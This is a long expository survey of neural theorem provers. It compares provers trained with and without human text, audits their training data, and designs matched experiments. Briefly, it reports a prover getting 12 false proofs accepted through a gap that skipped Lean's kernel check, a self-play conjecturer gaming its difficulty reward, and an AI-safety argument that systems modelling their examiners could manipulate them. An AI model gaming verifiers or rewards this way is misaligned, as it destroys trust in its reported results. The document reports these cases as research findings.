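# Comparing theorem provers trained with and without human text

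## What the comparison asks and how provers are trained

A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for a proof of a given mathematical statement. In the provers compared here, a neural network guides the search and a separate program checks every step, so people can trust a finished proof without trusting the network. The strongest provers now begin as language models, which learn to predict human writing before they learn to prove theorems. A prover can also begin from random weights and learn from formal or machine-generated mathematics, by search and by trial and error. Comparing the two kinds is a way to find out how much of a prover's behaviour comes from people.

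Suppose a prover trained with human text and one trained without it attempt the same 244 competition problems, and each proves 120. They might have proved the same 120 problems, or they might have none in common. If their successes were unrelated, they would overlap by chance on about 120 × 120 / 244, or 59, problems. People also find some of these problems easy and others very hard, so we can ask whether the prover trained with human text fails where people fail, and whether it does so more than the other prover. Where both provers succeed, we can ask whether one writes proofs that look more like a mathematician's. A solver's difficulty profile is the pattern of problems it finds easy and hard, apart from the total it solves. Its proof style is the set of measurable features of its finished proofs, such as their length or their intermediate claims.

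### Goals and tactics

An ordinary proof is an argument meant to convince a mathematician, and it skips steps the reader can fill in. A formal proof uses a language with exact rules and leaves no gaps for the reader to fill. People write and check formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, and the most relevant one here is Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the underlying object in Lean is a data structure that encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion, and that a core component, the kernel, verifies it. People usually build this object indirectly, through commands called tactics. A tactic either closes the current goal or replaces it with new ones.

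The Lean textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* has a very small example. Let p and q be any two statements, and suppose that proofs of both are already at hand under the names hp and hq. The goal is p ∧ q ∧ p, where ∧ means "and". These tactics prove it:

```
apply And.intro
· exact hp
· apply And.intro
  · exact hq
  · exact hp
```

The first line uses the rule that, to prove "A and B", it is enough to prove A and to prove B. This replaces the original goal with two goals, p and q ∧ p. The command `exact hp` closes the goal p because hp is a proof of p. Splitting q ∧ p in the same way leaves the goals q and p, which hq and hp close. No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

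That example involves almost no decisions. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that does involve one, a proof that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` leaves two goals, the case where k is zero and the step from k to k + 1. Someone had to decide to use induction and to do it on k. A habit of reasoning could show up in choices like these.

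### How a prover searches

In a typical step-by-step prover, the network takes the current goals as input and outputs a list of tactics worth trying, with probabilities, and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean runs the tactics. Some fail, and each of the others leads to a new set of goals, for which the network can generate more tactics. The result is a tree of partial proofs that is far too large to explore in full.

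Lample and colleagues' method repeats a cycle until it finds a proof or exhausts its search budget, the computation it may spend on the problem. Starting from the theorem, it follows the best-looking tactic at each goal down to goals it has not yet worked on. "Best-looking" combines the network's prior probability for the tactic with a running average, Q = W/N. Here N counts how often the search has chosen that tactic at that goal, and W adds up the values that came back. With few visits the prior dominates, and with many visits the average does. The network then suggests tactics for the unexplored goals, Lean tests them, and the new values travel back up the tree. A solved goal has value 1, a dead end has value 0, and anything else gets the network's estimate. Since a tactic is no use unless all the goals it leaves have proofs, the value passed upwards is a product:

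v(parent) = v(subgoal 1) × v(subgoal 2) × …

Two subgoals with estimated chances of 0.9 and 0.5 thus give 0.45. (The product assumes that the subgoals are independent, which Lample and colleagues adopt for simplicity.)

Theorem provers use searches similar to those of Go and chess programs, but a board position has a finite list of legal moves, while a goal in Lean allows unlimited tactics, so the prover has to sample them from the network. A tactic that the network almost never produces will almost never enter the search tree, however good it would have been. If human text has shaped which tactics the network tends to produce, it can therefore determine what the search finds under a fixed budget. A larger budget may partly offset this effect.

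Some provers do without a tree. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, distinguish provers that see Lean's response after every step from those that write an entire proof and submit it at the end. The whole-proof kind has to keep track of the changing goals unaided, but it suits language models, since it turns proving into ordinary text generation. Current practice has moved on again, to language models that work as agents, trying things in Lean and revising. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) reports that one such agent solved more problems within 8 attempts each than published whole-proof systems solved within 32. (The usual notation is pass@8 and pass@32: the share of problems solved within that many attempts.)

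### Reinforcement learning and text pretraining

In reinforcement learning, the prover attempts a large number of statements, Lean checks the attempts, and training adjusts the network so that tactics from successful proofs become more likely. Because the prover learns from its own attempts, it can in principle go beyond any proof it has been shown. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that Hubert and colleagues describe, gets a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies, which favours short proofs. When a goal splits into subgoals, only the longest branch counts, so subgoals that need 3 and 7 more tactics score −7 rather than the −10 that adding them would give. Because the reward rule affects proof style, two provers with different rules could write quite different proofs for reasons unrelated to human text.

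AlphaProof became much stronger during its main reinforcement learning phase. Afterward, it solved about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions of the same network could not reach that level even with far more search.

Text pretraining comes before all of this. The network reads a large body of human-written text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. AlphaProof was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Hubert and colleagues say the network needed this broad grasp of logical structure, programming syntax and mathematical language to learn effectively from the much smaller stock of formal proofs. Text can also supply the plan of a proof. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a model that turns natural-language proofs into Lean sketches, which list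 intermediate lemmas for the formal prover to prove. The decomposition of the problem, arguably the most human part of the work, then comes from a model trained on human mathematical prose.

The opposite condition has a weaker and a stricter form. "Without text pretraining" means that the network starts from random weights and sees no natural-language corpus, though it may still learn from formal proofs that people wrote. "Without human proofs" excludes those proofs too. The common phrase "from scratch" guarantees neither. Kripner and Straka use it for a prover whose training began with 10 billion tokens of text related to mathematics and code. Training can come closer to the stricter form in a small environment. Lample and colleagues built one for proving equations and inequalities, had no human proofs for it, and generated random theorems with proofs to train on. People still wrote the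 environment's rules and chose the 160 identities used to test the prover.

### What "inherited human reasoning" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and they are easy to run together.

A prover may inherit *knowledge* of mathematics that people discovered. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, holds more than 255,000 formal proofs, and any prover that can cite them has a large advantage, even if it has never processed a sentence of English. People also wrote the tactics, such as `linarith`, a single command that runs a whole method for finding contradictions in a set of inequalities.

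A prover trained on human text may pick up mathematicians' habits for approaching problems, such as trying induction first, looking for a symmetrical substitution, or adding a midpoint to a triangle. Proving the theorems does not require these particular habits. Mathematicians with a different history might have developed others, and so might a network trained without human text.

Or it may inherit a *representation of people*, meaning information in the network that could be used to work out what a person would believe, approve of or overlook. A model trained on general human text presumably holds a good deal of this information, which it may or may not use when proving theorems.

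If a prover struggles with the same problems as people, that is evidence mainly about which steps it tries first. A solver with a limited budget fails when it would try too many other steps before the one it needs. If text pretraining has taught a prover to try steps in roughly the order people do, it should also fail on problems that require a step people rarely think of. But the prover and people may also struggle with the same problem because they lack the same lemma, or because the problem is hard for any solver, as when a proof takes forty steps rather than four. A resemblance between one prover and people therefore proves little by itself. The comparison should measure how much more closely the text-pretrained prover follows the human pattern of difficulty than a counterpart trained without text, when both have the same library and tactics.

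Even a large excess would not show that the prover represents people. A ranking of tactics can reflect human preferences without containing any information about who had them or why, much as somebody can grow up with a regional accent and have no theory of their parents' psychology. Nor would the lack of an excess show that the prover doesn't represent people, because a language model could represent human psychology in detail and still prove theorems by a brute-force search unlike anything a person would do.

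### The case for avoiding human models

Representations of people matter because of an argument from AI safety. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged the field to put more work into capable AI systems that do not model humans, mainly because human judgement is a better check on a system that knows little about it. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network and the design looks good to its examiners. If the system knows about transit but not about the examiners, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. If it also has an accurate model of what they approve of, it may have used that model to make the design look good. Kumar and Garrabrant add that manipulating people is much easier with a good model of their psychology, and that the worst results of a programming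 error probably depend on the system having information about human preferences. They mention theorem proving as a complex task that can be specified without reference to people.

The main reply is that such systems would be safe largely because they would be of limited use. Most of what people want from AI depends on knowing what people want, so developers who leave that knowledge out will lose to those who include it. Leaving it out could also make systems less safe, because people who supervise how a system reasons, and not just its answers, teach it about themselves, and giving up that supervision is risky. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of the point about usefulness. They ask how anyone would get from a solved task like theorem proving to a better future, and they note that even abstract puzzles reveal some information about the people who set them. Theorem proving is a favourable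 case for their argument, since Lean's kernel checks proofs mechanically and can't be swayed by flattery. Provers can still game the checks, however. Kripner and Straka's prover got 12 false proofs accepted by exploiting a gap in an older interface to Lean, which skipped the kernel's check, and it needed no insight into its makers to do so.

### Two predictions

Everyone can agree that text pretraining helps, but there is disagreement about which of its effects last through long reinforcement learning. On the *inheritance* view, text passes on human ways of reasoning that persist, so a text-pretrained prover will continue to have difficulty with the problems people find hard, and to write proofs like theirs, more than an equally strong prover trained without text. On the *acceleration* view, text only speeds up training. A prover without text would eventually have developed the same methods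 because proof demands them, so any difference in proof style or in which problems are difficult should shrink as training continues.

Research on related questions partly supports each side. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes language models pretrained on human chess games and then improved by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, with a further test in mathematics. Models with longer pretraining improved faster, which fits the acceleration view. They also finished stronger, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that all models reach the same endpoint, unless the reinforcement learning simply stopped too early. Both results concern strength, and two equally strong models could still fail on different problems.

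The training recipe may matter more than either view implies. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained model with reinforcement learning applied after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples). After fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the success rate within 32 attempts, so the model became more reliable on a narrower range of problems. Applied directly, reinforcement learning raised both rates. Narrowing would tend to preserve the model's existing habits, while broadening gives it a chance to lose them. Difficulty and style also need not change together. A reward for short proofs could make a prover's proofs stop looking human while it still struggles with the problems that people find hard.

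## Recording what human material each prover received

Comparing provers trained with and without human text requires knowing which ones received it, and a prover's name and its paper's abstract are unreliable guides. Human material can reach a prover through seven channels: general text, mathematical text, code, human-written formal proofs, human-written problem statements, the library and tactics, and the reward. An auditor should check all seven at each stage of training and when the prover attempts new problems. The audit must also cover any other model that supplied data. If a language model translated the problems or planned the proofs, human text has influenced the prover even if the prover's own network never processed English.

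### Text and code

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 received human text twice. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter general-purpose language model already trained on prose, mathematics and code. They then prompted DeepSeek-V3 to reason about hard theorems in natural language and to write a Lean sketch of each proof, with every intermediate claim ending in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. A smaller prover tried to fill the gaps. When it could not prove a theorem directly but could prove all the pieces, Ren and colleagues joined the pieces into a full proof and attached DeepSeek-V3's reasoning to it. They trained the large model on a few hundred of these examples before reinforcement learning. The finished prover solved 82.4% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a standard set of formalised competition problems, with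 up to 32 attempts at each.

AlphaProof is harder to classify because it involved two networks. A 3-billion-parameter network did the proving, while a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general-purpose language model, translated problems into Lean. The proving network trained on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, going through them about 50 times. But Hubert and colleagues, discussing possible leaks of test problems, mention a broad web corpus, with all Lean code removed, that might have included solutions to some past competition problems. An auditor should probably record some general text for the prover and a great deal for the translator.

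Gemini also helped after training had ended, so an audit that covered only training would leave this help out. For each of the hardest test problems, Gemini wrote variants for AlphaProof to practise on, and together with simpler programs it produced hundreds of thousands of them. Its prompts drew on 791 examples of heuristics in the tradition of George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as simplifying a problem, generalising it or looking for an analogy. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, where some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers and AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong ones.

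NanoProof, Kripner and Straka's prover, was trained on far less text, and of a narrower kind. It used 10 billion tokens from a collection of mathematical web pages that also contains code. Kripner and Straka tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, but they saw no improvement and left it out of the final run. After reinforcement learning, NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems within 16 attempts. NanoProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 differ enormously in size as well as in how much text they were trained on.

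Some provers contain a "language model" that was never trained on human language. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for plane geometry, has one with a vocabulary of 757 tokens. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained it entirely on machine-generated theorems in a specialised geometry notation. "Language model" describes only the kind of network and how it learns, so an auditor still has to find out what the tokens were.

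### Formal proofs that people wrote

AlphaProof and NanoProof both learned to use Lean by imitating people. AlphaProof trained on about 300,000 steps from Mathlib, each pairing a goal with the tactic a person had applied to it. These steps contain only about 5 million tokens of tactics, far fewer than the pretraining data, but they made up a tenth of the training data throughout the main reinforcement learning phase, according to the supplement to Hubert et al. NanoProof learned from 258,000 Mathlib steps and also kept some in its later training data. If human habits persisted in either prover, that would be weak support for the inheritance view, since both kept training on human proofs throughout.

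A prover may also copy the form of human proofs. Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nazrin* that a published formal proof reflects how its author chose to present the argument and gives little insight into how to find it. For example, proving that the sum of two functions approaches the sum of their limits requires choosing a small distance δ. The finished proof gives δ near the start, although its author could work out a suitable value only after exploring the later steps.

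Aniva and colleagues wrote an algorithm that converts such proofs into a searchable order, using a small set of "atomic" tactics. At any point these tactics allow only a finite number of moves, and they can leave δ blank until later steps determine it. The team trained their prover, Nazrin, on the converted proofs and by reinforcement learning. Nazrin is a graph neural network, which takes in the structure of a formula instead of a string of text. It had no text pretraining but did learn from human proofs. The conversion removed much of the human authors' presentation but would mostly preserve their choice of lemmas and general line of argument. Kripner and Straka made a milder change to their data, splitting compound steps into simpler ones.

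Other researchers removed human proofs from training altogether. The clearest evidence of the effect comes from DeepHOL, Google's prover for the proof assistant HOL Light. *HOList* (2019) introduced the original version, which imitates human proofs and then improves by reinforcement learning. In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) trained a version called DeepHOL Zero, which kept the human library, theorem statements and tactics but learned only from its own proofs. It proved 56.3% of the validation theorems, against 59.9% for a version that also learned from human proofs. An earlier prover trained purely by imitation proved 49.95%. In this setting, human proofs added a few percentage points once reinforcement learning was available.

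That small gap depended on a hand-made aid to exploration. At each step DeepHOL can cite any of roughly 10,000 earlier theorems, and an untrained network can't identify the relevant ones, so it rarely finds a proof to learn from. Without this aid, the version with no human proofs reached only 7.0%. Bansal and colleagues had it also try theorems that share symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols. A symbol that occurs in n of N theorems gets the weight log(N/n), so a symbol in 10 of 10,000 theorems counts about ten times as much as one in half of them (6.9 against 0.7, using natural logarithms).

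They chose between three versions of this rule by checking which best recovered the theorems that people had cited in a sample of human proofs. Those proofs therefore influenced the network's design, although it never trained on them. The jump from 7.0% to 56.3% is also a reason for caution in comparisons of this kind. A prover without human data may do badly because it explores badly, and a fairly crude rule about shared symbols may be enough to fix that.

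### Problem statements

A prover that never sees a human proof can still learn from problems that people chose. AlphaProof's practice problems began as about 1 million problems in natural language, which the Gemini translator turned into about 80 million Lean statements by producing many versions of each. To train the translator, experts had formalised about 2,500 problems by hand and written out their reasoning for about 50 of them. The final version of the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems at the first attempt, so many of the 80 million statements are presumably problems that no person set. Hubert and colleagues kept them because the prover can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

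NanoProof practised on 96,967 machine-translated statements, and DeepHOL Zero on 10,214 theorems from HOL Light's library. For TacticZero, a prover for the proof assistant HOL4, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021, *TacticZero*) took only 1,342 theorems from HOL4's core library. They trained the prover on four-fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest. It found its own proofs for 132 of the 268 test theorems. All 1,342 were already known to be provable with TacticZero's tactics, so the selection gave the prover help that a random set of true statements would not have given.

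AlphaGeometry generates its own problems. A program draws nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises, and a symbolic engine derives everything it can from each. The program then traces a conclusion back to the premises its proof needed. In one example, the proof that line HA is perpendicular to line BC uses two points, D and E, that are not needed to construct either line. The program moves D and E from the problem into the proof, where they become auxiliary constructions, objects that the proof introduces and the problem does not mention. After removing duplicates, Trinh and colleagues had 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with auxiliary constructions, and the network learned from these to suggest useful points. Using these suggestions and the symbolic engine's deductions, AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems.

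Minimo goes further, because it has no ready-made engine to solve its problems. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly initialised network the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory and had it invent statements and try to prove them. An untrained network would output gibberish, so a program restricts it, one piece at a time, to continuations that keep the statement well formed. A proof search then tests each statement. If it finds a proof, the program rates the statement as harder the less probable that proof was under the current network, and it trains the network to produce statements that are hard but provable. Failed searches also supply data, because the program can relabel the true facts they reach as theorems with proofs. Minimo also improved on theorems from a logic textbook and from the Natural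 Number Game, a set of beginners' exercises in Lean, without training on either.

### What stays human without any text

Even Minimo did not invent its axioms, and every prover needs rules, a set of moves and a training signal that somebody designed.

The library a prover uses affects how many steps a proof takes, because a fact already in the library can be cited in one step. When Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, they added about 100 elementary theorems and some definitions and tactics that Mathlib lacked. They could not use AlphaProof for Olympiad plane geometry because Mathlib's coverage of basic notions such as incircles was too limited to state many of the problems. Someone who scored AlphaProof on those problems without knowing this might conclude that the prover was incapable of geometry.

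The moves, deduction rules and predicates a prover is given also draw on a lot of human knowledge. TacticZero chooses from nine tactics, one of which starts a proof by induction. AlphaGeometry trained on no human proofs, but its generator can take the centroid or an excentre of a triangle in a single action, and Trinh and colleagues credit such actions for its rediscovery of some fairly complex known theorems. People named those points because they had proved useful. AlphaGeometry's deduction rules come from earlier human-designed geometry software, and the designers chose the predicates, such as "collinear" or "equal segments", that it uses to state everything.

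Recording the library and tactics matters even if both provers share them. A library that people built for their own proofs makes human-style proofs shorter, and a prover with a limited search budget tends to find short proofs. The prover trained without human text will then look more human, which shrinks the measured difference between the two. A difference that is small with a library like Mathlib might therefore be larger in an environment with less human-written material, such as Minimo's, though provers there are so far much weaker.

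Rewards vary in how much human guidance they carry, and a reward for a correct proof carries very little. TacticZero gets 5 points for proving a theorem, or 15 for one it has rarely proved, and loses 5 for failing. It also gets 0.1 for a step that creates new subgoals and 0.2 for closing one, and these step rewards reflect its designers' view of progress. Ren and colleagues built even more guidance into the reward for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. They noticed during training that its proofs often departed from the plans in its natural-language reasoning, so in the early steps of training they penalised proofs that left out the planned lemmas. Accuracy improved, especially on complex theorems. But if its proofs contain the sort of intermediate claims a mathematician would make, that is partly because of this penalty, so they are poor evidence that human habits survive reinforcement learning on their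 own.

### The audit as a table

In the table below, "via" means the material reached the prover through another model. "Likely" marks an inference about the contents of a large pretraining collection.

| Prover | General text | Mathematical text | Code | Human formal proofs | Human problem statements | Library and tactics | Reward or training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely, in the base model's data | Yes, many machine-translated | Lean | Correct proof; early on, also keeping the planned lemmas |
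| AlphaProof | Some; much more via Gemini | Yes | Yes, without Lean code | 300,000 steps | About 1 million, expanded to 80 million | Lean and Mathlib, with additions | −1 per tactic |
| NanoProof | Via the translated problems | 10 billion tokens, including code | Some | 258,000 steps | 96,967, machine-translated | Lean and Mathlib | Shallow proof trees |
| Nazrin | No | No | No | Yes, in atomic steps | Yes, library theorems | Lean's libraries; new atomic tactics | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
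| DeepHOL Zero | No | No | No | In design only | 10,214 for training | HOL Light | Its own successful proofs |
| TacticZero | No | No | No | No | 1,342, including the test set | HOL4; nine tactics | Proofs, plus points for progress |
| AlphaGeometry | No | No | No | No | For testing only | Human-chosen constructions and rules | Predicting machine-generated proofs |
| Minimo | No | No | No | No | For testing only | Axioms and basic proof rules | Hard but provable statements; proofs found |

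The last five provers all lack text pretraining. Nazrin fails the stricter condition, "without human proofs", and DeepHOL Zero meets it only if the condition applies to training and not to design. None of the five is a good match for comparison with any of the first three. For example, AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof differ in text pretraining, but also in mathematics, formal language, size and search method, so any of these could explain a difference in which problems are hard for them.

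### Misleading labels

"From scratch" has at least three meanings among these systems. Wu and colleagues use it in their paper's title to mean learning without human proofs, though they first trained TacticZero's formula encoder on 4,360 definitions and theorems from HOL4's library. Trinh and colleagues use it for a network that starts with random weights and trains only on synthetic data. Kripner and Straka, whose prover began with human text, use it to mean that they did not build on another group's pretrained model. They released the whole pipeline, so anyone can repeat it from the beginning.

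The "Zero" in DeepHOL Zero means that the prover learned without human *proofs*, though it had more than 10,000 human theorems to practise on. Similarly, "without human demonstrations" in the title of the AlphaGeometry paper means without worked solutions. AlphaGeometry did use human-written deduction rules, as the paper openly states.

"Without pretraining" is especially easy to misread as "without human text." Trinh and colleagues report that AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems without pretraining, compared with 25 for the full system. The pretraining they removed was on synthetic geometry proofs, and neither version was trained on human text, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of human text.

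"Synthetic" can mislead in the other direction. AlphaGeometry's synthetic data came from random sampling and a symbolic engine. Ren and colleagues also call their starting examples synthetic, but those examples contain natural-language reasoning from a model trained on human writing. It is safer to drop all these labels and state what each prover's training left out.

### When provers set their own problems

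Self-play could reduce a prover's reliance on human-written problem statements, because a conjecturer invents statements for a solver to prove. In principle both can keep improving, but in practice the conjecturer tends to drift towards statements that are difficult but pointless. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated without becoming deeper. They add that the developers of STP, a self-play prover built on a pretrained language model, filtered out inelegant statements.

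Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the drift in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They started self-play from the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had already been trained on plenty of human text, and gave it 3,323 target problems. For each unsolved target, the conjecturer wrote a related but simpler problem, which the solver attempted eight times. The conjecturer's reward for difficulty was 1 − s, where s was the share of attempts that succeeded, but it was zero if the solver never succeeded or the problem was among the easiest 30%. A problem solved once in eight attempts earned 0.875, and one solved four times earned at most 0.5.

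This rule rewards the conjecturer for any problem the solver finds hard, whether or not the solver learns from it. With only this difficulty reward, the conjecturer learned to write long conclusions joined by "or", which eventually appeared in more than 80% of its problems. Bailey and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the reward by a score from a "guide", a language model that judged whether a problem was relevant to its target and cleanly stated. The share of "or" conclusions then stayed close to that of the target problems. They estimate from curves fitted to the results that the full method would eventually solve 7% more of the targets than ordinary reinforcement learning.

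The remedy reintroduces human judgement. The guide had learned from human text, and Bailey and colleagues read generated problems during a long trial run, noted their flaws, and revised the guide's instructions to mark such problems down. "Relevant" also meant relevant to targets that came from human mathematics.

Chen and Li propose a more mathematical substitute for taste. They treat theorems as points on a graph and link two theorems when provers of a given kind succeed on them at nearly the same rate. They would reward a conjecturer for spreading its problems across the graph. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's six are all in a single cluster, that prover has fewer new theorems within a step or two of them. This method wouldn't require anyone to judge elegance, but the links depend on which provers define the graph. If those are pretrained language models, as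 in Chen and Li's own example, human text could still influence which theorems count as similar.

Drift makes it hard to interpret the failures of a prover that sets its own problems. If Minimo's successors did badly on Olympiad problems, it might be because they had practised on very different theorems, and we would learn little about whether they reason like people. A study of text pretraining can avoid this problem by giving both provers the same human-written statements to practise on, but its results might not carry over to a prover that had never seen a human-written problem.

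## Training two provers that differ only in text pretraining

Published provers usually differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of text pretraining, even when they share a formal language. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Lean prover that solved 86.1% of the MiniF2F test problems within 32 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times larger, solved 82.4%. The smaller prover had different formal training data and a different training recipe, which evidently more than made up for its size. Such differences could hide an effect of text pretraining or be mistaken for one.

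Thor and LISA, two provers for the proof assistant Isabelle, are much more alike, but *Thor* (2022) lists three differences between their language models. Thor's has 700 million parameters instead of 163 million, it sees the previous proof step, and it samples tactics at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tactics more common. Thor's language model alone proved 39.0% of the theorems in an Isabelle benchmark called PISA, and *Magnushammer* (2023) reports 33.2% for LISA. These scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

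A difference in formal language is worse, because it affects which problems are hard. Metamath, a proof assistant built on a single rule of substitution, has no high-level tactics. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) generated Metamath proofs of sums with numbers of up to 18 digits. These proofs averaged 94 steps, while other proof assistants generally need one tactic. If a Metamath prover fails on a problem with heavy arithmetic and a Lean prover solves it, the reason may be Metamath.

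Kripner and Straka warn that their comparison of NanoProof with other provers mixes different Lean versions, search budgets and rules for counting attempts. They also point out that several stronger provers started from language models whose training text is undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether that text contains test problems or their solutions, a problem known as contamination.

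### What a matched pair holds fixed

The alternative is to train two provers for the purpose and make them alike in everything except text pretraining.

| Part of the experiment | What the two provers get |
|---|---|
| Network | The same architecture and number of parameters |
| Weights before formal training | Random for one; for the other, the result of training on a named collection of text |
| Formal proofs to imitate | The same proofs, in the same order |
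| Practice problems | The same statements, and the same rule for choosing among them |
| Reward, library and tactics | Identical, down to the software version |
| Search | The same method and budget |
| Test problems | The same problems, with copies and solutions removed from the text |

A prover with random weights cannot start with reinforcement learning in Lean because, as Lample and colleagues explain, it would never produce a valid tactic. Both provers therefore have to imitate formal proofs first. The stricter condition, "without human proofs", would require machine-generated proofs at this stage instead of Mathlib's.

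The two provers will also practise on different theorems if the training program chooses problems based on each prover's results. NanoProof's program, for example, gives less weight to theorems that the prover has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved, so the stronger prover soon moves on to harder theorems. This is acceptable if the aim is to measure the total effect of text pretraining. To test whether early habits persist when both provers get the same practice, an experimenter would need a second version of the experiment with a fixed schedule of problems.

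The experimenter also has to decide when to stop training. A text-pretrained network starts ahead, so a comparison after a short period of training mostly measures the head start. Saving copies of both provers throughout training lets the experimenter check whether the gap is closing and later compare the provers at equal strength. A learning rate that works well for a pretrained network may work poorly for one with random weights, so tuning it separately for each prover, with the same number of trials, is fairer than using the same value for both.

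Comparing two provers that differ only in text pretraining cannot show whether human text in particular matters or whether any large body of structured data would have worked as well. Testing that requires a third prover, pretrained on structured data other than text.

### How many training runs

Two networks with the same design and data can still turn out differently because training involves random choices. Kripner and Straka ran NanoProof's reinforcement learning three times and got between 51.2% and 51.6% on the MiniF2F validation problems, a difference of about one problem out of 244. But all three runs started from the same supervised network, so this difference reflects the theorems and tactics sampled during reinforcement learning, not the effect of different initial weights. Comparing a matched pair requires complete runs that each start from new random weights.

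Three runs of each kind would be too few for a firm conclusion. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if text pretraining did nothing, all three pretrained provers would outscore all three others one time in 20. With five runs of each kind, the pretrained provers would all outscore the others by chance only one time in 252.

Repeated runs matter even more for difficulty profiles. Suppose two provers trained without text both succeed or both fail on 85% of the problems, and a prover trained with text matches each of them on 84%. Text has then had almost no effect on which problems are hard. If the second figure were 70%, the effect would be large. An experimenter with only one run of each kind would have only the second figure, and couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to text.

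### The tokenizer and the notation

A tokenizer divides a language model's text into tokens. Tokenizers for general language models are built for ordinary text and may split a mathematical symbol into several tokens. A prover without text pretraining could instead use a tokenizer made for the formal language, but then the two provers would differ in their tokenizers as well as their pretraining. Using the general tokenizer for both avoids this difference, but it may put the prover without text pretraining at a disadvantage, and the choice of tokens also gives that prover a little information about human writing.

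Researchers can test whether the tokenizer matters by training the textless prover twice, once with each tokenizer. If the two versions perform alike, the tokenizer does not explain the difference between the textless and pretrained provers. The same check works for input format, since a pretrained model may do better when a problem resembles the prose it was trained on.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, tested whether the tokenizer and the language of the training data affected AlphaGeometry2, the successor to AlphaGeometry. They trained networks of the same design with custom tokenizers of a few thousand tokens and with a general one of 300,000 tokens, and performance on Olympiad problems stayed the same. They also translated all the training data from their geometry notation into English, and a model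 of the same size got the same results.

The English in this test was very stiff, though. The notation `coll a d g` became "a d g are collinear", and a statement that two lengths are equal became an equation. The data still came from random diagrams and contained no explanations by people. The result suggests that wording makes little difference in geometry, but it doesn't show what a network might learn from the content of human mathematical writing. It also may not hold for other formal languages. Polu and Sutskever used one general tokenizer throughout their Metamath experiments and saw preliminary signs that a specialised one would help.

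### GPT-f: a clear gain from text

Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f (2020) is now of historical interest as a prover, but their ablation (an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed) is still one of the closest things to a matched pair. GPT-f works backwards from a goal by choosing an earlier theorem and saying what to substitute for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can use the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other, but it has to supply the third thing, which is 4 + 1 in the Metamath library's proof. Such terms are hard to find mechanically, and Polu and Sutskever hoped a language model could supply them.

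They trained networks of two sizes, with and without text pretraining. They pretrained on 260 billion tokens of CommonCrawl, a collection of web pages. For some of the pretrained networks, they added another 16 billion tokens, either of code from GitHub or of "WebMath", a mixture of GitHub code, mathematics papers, and questions and answers from Math StackExchange. They then trained every network on the same formal proofs and used the same search, with 32 candidate steps per goal, up to 128 goals per search and four searches per theorem. The table gives the share of about 1,000 held-out theorems that each network proved.

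| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| CommonCrawl | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| CommonCrawl, then GitHub | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| CommonCrawl, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

Pretraining on WebMath improved the larger network by 11.0 percentage points and the smaller one by 5.8. Without text, the larger network beat the smaller one by only 2.6 points, so the smaller network with WebMath did better than the larger one without it. Size probably helped so little without text because the larger network had too little formal data to make use of its extra parameters. That network went through the formal data about 18 times before its performance on held-out proofs stopped improving.

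The main result, an 11-point gain, is too large to be an accident of which theorems were in the test. If two provers attempt the same n theorems and their results differ on a fraction d of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly √(d/n). With 1,000 theorems and d = 0.2, that is 1.4 points, and the gain is about eight times as large. The gap between GitHub and WebMath, about one point at each size, is smaller than the standard error.

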